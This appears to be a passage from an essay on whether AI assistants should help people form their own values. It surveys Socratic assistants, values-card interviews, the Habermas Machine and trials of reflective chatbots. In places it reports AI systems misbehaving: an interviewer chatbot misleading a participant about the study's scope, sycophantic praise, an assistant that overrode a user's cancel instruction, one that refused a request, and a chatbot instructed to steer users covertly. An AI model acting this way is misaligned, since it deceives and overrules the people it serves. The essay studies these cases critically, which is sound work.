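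Replacing people with AI raters would save money but wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the 15 models Wu tested noticed when they were told they had chosen the answer they had rejected. But when pressed to change their minds, they typically gave in about 91% of the time. AI raters have also learned from human writing and human ratings, so they may have absorbed any shift that has already happened.

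Ratings might be better if they were collected more slowly. Wu suggests having raters commit to their criteria before they choose, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests asking people again after several weeks. Both take time and money. The assistant also has longer to influence a person before a later rating, so a company would again have to choose between the rater's initial values and final ones.

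To detect a shift that all regular users share, a company would need raters who do not share it. It could record how much each rater uses assistants and have a panel of people who rarely use them judge the same answers. Such people are unusual and may differ from everyone else for reasons unrelated to AI, so a gap between the groups could signal a shift but would not measure it. The gap also would not show which group judged better. If raters are meant to represent the public, a company can't simply prefer the panel that rarely uses assistants, because people who use them every day have as much right to a say as anyone else.

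## Assistants designed to help people work out their own values

Better ratings would help companies learn more about what people want, but they would do little for someone who has not yet worked that out, like the bookkeeper asking whether to give up her job. Some philosophers and designers think an assistant could help her by making her better at forming her own values instead of supplying them for her.

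There is a reasonable case for assistants designed to help people work out their own values. When two of a person's values conflict, she may have nobody to talk to who is patient and has no stake in her decision. An assistant has no such stake, and it can ask for more when an answer is thin, remember what she said the day before, and list considerations she has missed. If autonomy is partly a set of skills, as Diana Meyers holds, practice with a good questioner might strengthen it.

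### One question, three answers

Suppose the bookkeeper types, "Should I give up my job to look after my father?" An assistant could answer in at least three ways.

| Kind of answer | Reply |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Keep your job. You have carried the family for years, a carer can meet his needs, and you would come to resent him. |
| Questions | Which way are you leaning, and why? If your brother were the one living nearby, would you expect him to give up his job? |
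| Options with reasons | You could move in, which gives your father company he trusts but costs you your income. You could hire a carer, which keeps your job but may feel to him like being handed over. Or you could work part-time for six months and then decide. Much depends on how he feels about strangers and what the job means to you. |

The verdict is the easiest to act on, but the assistant has already ranked her independence above her loyalty. The questions leave her to do all the work, including the ranking. With the options, she still has to choose, but the assistant has decided which ones to mention and how to describe them, and "handed over" is hardly neutral.

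### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argued for an AI assistant that asks people questions, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They first reject a machine that settles moral questions for people. Even if it judged well, they argue, people who obeyed it would lose practice at making moral judgments, and a society that never questioned the machine's values could not change its mind the way earlier societies did about slavery.

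Lara and Deckers also reject a milder proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, in which a person ranks values from a list and the machine recommends whatever follows from the ranking. The user only has to accept or refuse the recommendation. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than she did before using it. Lara and Deckers also doubt that she would often question her ranking.

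In Lara and Deckers's own design, the user starts the discussion and makes the final decision. Suppose the bookkeeper begins by saying that a good daughter looks after her father herself. The assistant asks what evidence she has that he would do worse with a carer. It asks what she means by "looks after", since arranging good care might count, and whether a good son has the same duty. It tells her how philosophers have argued about such duties and where her view differs from common opinion. Lara and Deckers imagined a system that could monitor its user's body and surroundings, so it might also warn her that she has slept badly. She then makes her decision, and the assistant helps her carry it out.

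Lara and Deckers describe a similar early teaching program. It presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time, the program prompted users to say whether the doctors should grant his request, then showed them information that might make them reconsider.

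The Socratic assistant is less neutral than it sounds. Lara and Deckers want it to favour no ethical theory, but they also want it to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgments coherent. Many thoughtful people have several values and no single principle that unites them. If the bookkeeper weighed loyalty against independence case by case, she would keep failing this test, though there might be nothing wrong with her thinking. *AI moral enhancement* proposes using several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, so that the questions would at least not all come from one outlook.

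Nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially when Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* discussed it, though Lara had heard from interested companies. Anyone can now ask an ordinary chatbot to question them in this way, but they have to think to ask.

### Interviews about what people notice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a chatbot interviewer, running on GPT-4, to learn which values people thought ChatGPT should follow and to combine them into a guide for training AI models. People asked about their values tend to offer slogans, rules or goals, so the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making a choice.

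For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something she cherishes. If a participant answered with a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time she had lived by the value, or about someone she admired and what that person would notice. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could correct the card. Such cards can distinguish values that share a name. One person's honesty might involve noticing the limits of her evidence, and another's might involve noticing how her words could mislead.

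To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. The researchers considered a value wiser than another if it clarified what was important about the other or balanced it with further concerns. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, and these arrows formed a "moral graph". For a question about a boy who refused to do his homework, one arrow ran from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity.

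Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, who typically took 15 minutes. Of these, 97% ended up with a card and 89.1% felt well represented. When participants saw their value's position in the graph, 89% thought it was fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants also reported a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

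People gave these impressions straight after the exercise, and nobody checked whether the cards predicted their later choices. In Wu's experiment on choice blindness, people readily defended answers they had just rejected, so a person's acceptance of a well-written card is weak evidence that it is accurate. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people.

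A transcript they published is less reassuring than the survey. A Christian participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the baby feels pain. Under questioning, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she now turned to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The card did not mention the baby. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion, and when the chatbot asked whether she would accept the card anyway, she said no. The chatbot told her the process concerned only ChatGPT's conversations with her, and asked again. This was misleading, because the study was collecting values to guide a model's answers to everyone. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended.

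Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success in finding the personal value behind an ideological statement. But the belief that abortion kills someone may be what she cares about. The interview made her view easier to reconcile with other people's partly by leaving out the point they dispute.

### The Habermas Machine

Another system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, helps groups find a statement they can agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had small groups of people in Britain write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so the system could choose one with broad support. Members criticized the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of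 human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

People can agree on a statement without understanding their own values. The members responded to the machine's drafts, so nobody had to answer another member's objection in person. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should support deliberation while people make the judgments, but they warn that language models often underrepresent minority views in summaries. The bookkeeper and her brother could use such a system to draft an agreement about their father's care, but they would still need to talk if she wanted to understand why he was angry.

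### Two tests of reflective chatbots

The evidence on assistants that help individuals reflect is mixed. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some answered questions in a written survey, while others discussed nearly identical questions with a GPT-4o chatbot. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot's users ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful, with a slightly weaker sense of purpose. They were also a little more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers.

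More doubt is not necessarily a bad result. It might benefit someone who has drifted into accountancy, and a Socratic assistant is supposed to unsettle people. But the transcripts suggest that hard questions were not what caused the doubt. The chatbot praised participants in 52% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%, and more than half the participants were never challenged.

The assistant did keep asking people to decide, about ten times each on average, whereas each question appeared only once in the written survey. When someone declined to choose, for example by combining two options, the assistant almost always asked again, and the commitments people then made were the weakest in the study. People who were asked more often ended up more doubtful, even after the researchers controlled for their initial doubts. The pressure may have caused the doubt, or the assistant may have asked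 undecided people more often.

This result is awkward for anyone building a reflective chatbot, because a list of good questions costs almost nothing and seems to have helped people settle on a plan at least as well as a chatbot did.

The way a chatbot chooses its questions may matter, though. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to have a child or care for a relative. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to one of two chatbots, neither of which gave advice. One chose its questions from the conversation so far. The other sorted each person's thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It counted the thoughts in each category and assessed how far the person had developed them, then asked about something she had neglected or invited her to say more.

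Among people who used the sorting chatbot, 72% agreed that it had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of those who used the simpler one. The simpler chatbot also pushed people towards analytical language, whatever style they had started with, which is an unintended form of homogenization. But some of the sorting chatbot's prepared questions were about what people's hearts wanted and what their guts felt, which could have raised both its ratings and the number of emotional words people used. The two chatbots did about equally well at helping people elaborate on their thoughts.

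Neither study compared a reflective assistant with one that gives advice, or tested how people handled a later decision alone. The trial of unaided moral reasoning proposed earlier would do both.

### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules about users' independence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on it, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's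 long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account of autonomy, because someone whose outlook an assistant has strongly shaped may well endorse relying on it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes the practice of writing values down as plain text and lists the Model Spec as an example. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, for instance, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the model should provide them, refuse, or explain the concepts. "Independent thinking" is just as open to interpretation. The bookkeeper might think hardest after being asked a question, or after hearing a blunt opinion that annoyed her.

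There is little direct evidence on whether models follow these rules. *Who's in Charge?* describes Claude passing verdicts on users' partners and relatives, but those conversations took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution. The audit by Nepal and colleagues, which compared a chatbot's behaviour with its written instructions, gives some reason for doubt. The chatbot mostly obeyed rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, which it met 72% of the time. Although its instructions also told it to ask gently challenging questions and not to validate everything users said, it challenged people no more often than it had under earlier instructions that didn't mention challenging them.

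GPT-4o is an old model, and these instructions came in a prompt. Companies can also change a model's manner through training, as Anthropic did when it halved sycophancy about relationships in its stress test. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules about manner that someone can check, such as no praise in a message that asks for a decision. They also suggest giving a second model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session.

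### Acting on a person's considered values

An assistant could go further and act on what it has learned about a person's values. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls such assistants value-stewardship agents. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, the agent would find out whether she cared about enjoying physical activity or about her test results, and plan accordingly. It would also try to distinguish passing impulses from values she would endorse on reflection, to prevent the value collapse the paper warns about. The paper leaves open how anyone could reliably tell such help from subtle manipulation.

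Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when an assistant gives more weight to its picture of a user than to her instructions. In an experiment with 360 people, the instruction was to cancel something, but one version of the assistant wrote a letter suspending it instead. Of the people given this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Others may have decided that suspension was wiser, or settled for the letter they were given. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

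The bookkeeper might have told an assistant for years that family comes first, and now ask it to write to her brother that she will not move in with their father. The assistant could treat this as a lapse and write that she can't move in yet. She might send the letter without noticing the change, and her family would go on expecting her to move in. If the assistant instead pointed out that her request conflicts with what she used to say, she could explain that she had changed her mind.

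It can still be useful for an assistant to remember what someone has said. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt after several "final" attempts, and the assistant refused, calling it procrastination. The assistant may have been right, but it can't tell from a person's history whether her latest wish is a lapse or the start of a better-considered value. Designers who let an assistant overrule her have to decide which it will assume.

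### Steering by questions and refusing to advise

An assistant that asks questions can still steer people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes a persuasive chatbot that was told to sound calm and neutral, restate the person's reasons before adding a new perspective, and end each round with a key question. It was also told never to reveal which way it was guiding people. A transcript could look much like the conversation that Lara and Deckers had in mind.

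To test whether an assistant that asks questions steers its users, researchers could give it to people who start with opposite views. If it only helps them think, some should move in each direction, and others should keep their view but defend it better. If nearly everyone reached the same view, the questions might have uncovered a good reason for it or might have led people to it, and researchers would need to read the questions closely to tell which.

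Many users would rather get answers than questions. Ten participants in the study by Tarvirdians and colleagues complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said they had expected advice, and Claude's users tend to approve of conversations in which it makes a judgment for them. A company whose assistant only asked questions would probably lose customers to one whose assistant gave answers.

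Refusing to advise could be dangerous for someone with an abusive partner, and even when less is at stake, it can be paternalistic. An assistant that makes the bookkeeper work everything out herself has decided for her how much she should examine her own values. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake in technology for disabled people. Designers who think autonomy means living as much as possible like people without disabilities can impose that standard on users who have their own ways of being independent. An assistant that refuses to advise may do the same to someone who has thought about it and prefers to take advice.

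Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice. The order probably matters too. An assistant could first ask the bookkeeper what she is inclined to do and why, then tell her what she has overlooked, and give its own opinion if she still wants one. She would still make the decision herself, but she wouldn't have to plead for an answer. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI would improve on human moral teaching only if it aimed to increase people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves. To find out whether this design increased that capacity, researchers would have to see how the bookkeeper handled her next hard decision without the assistant.
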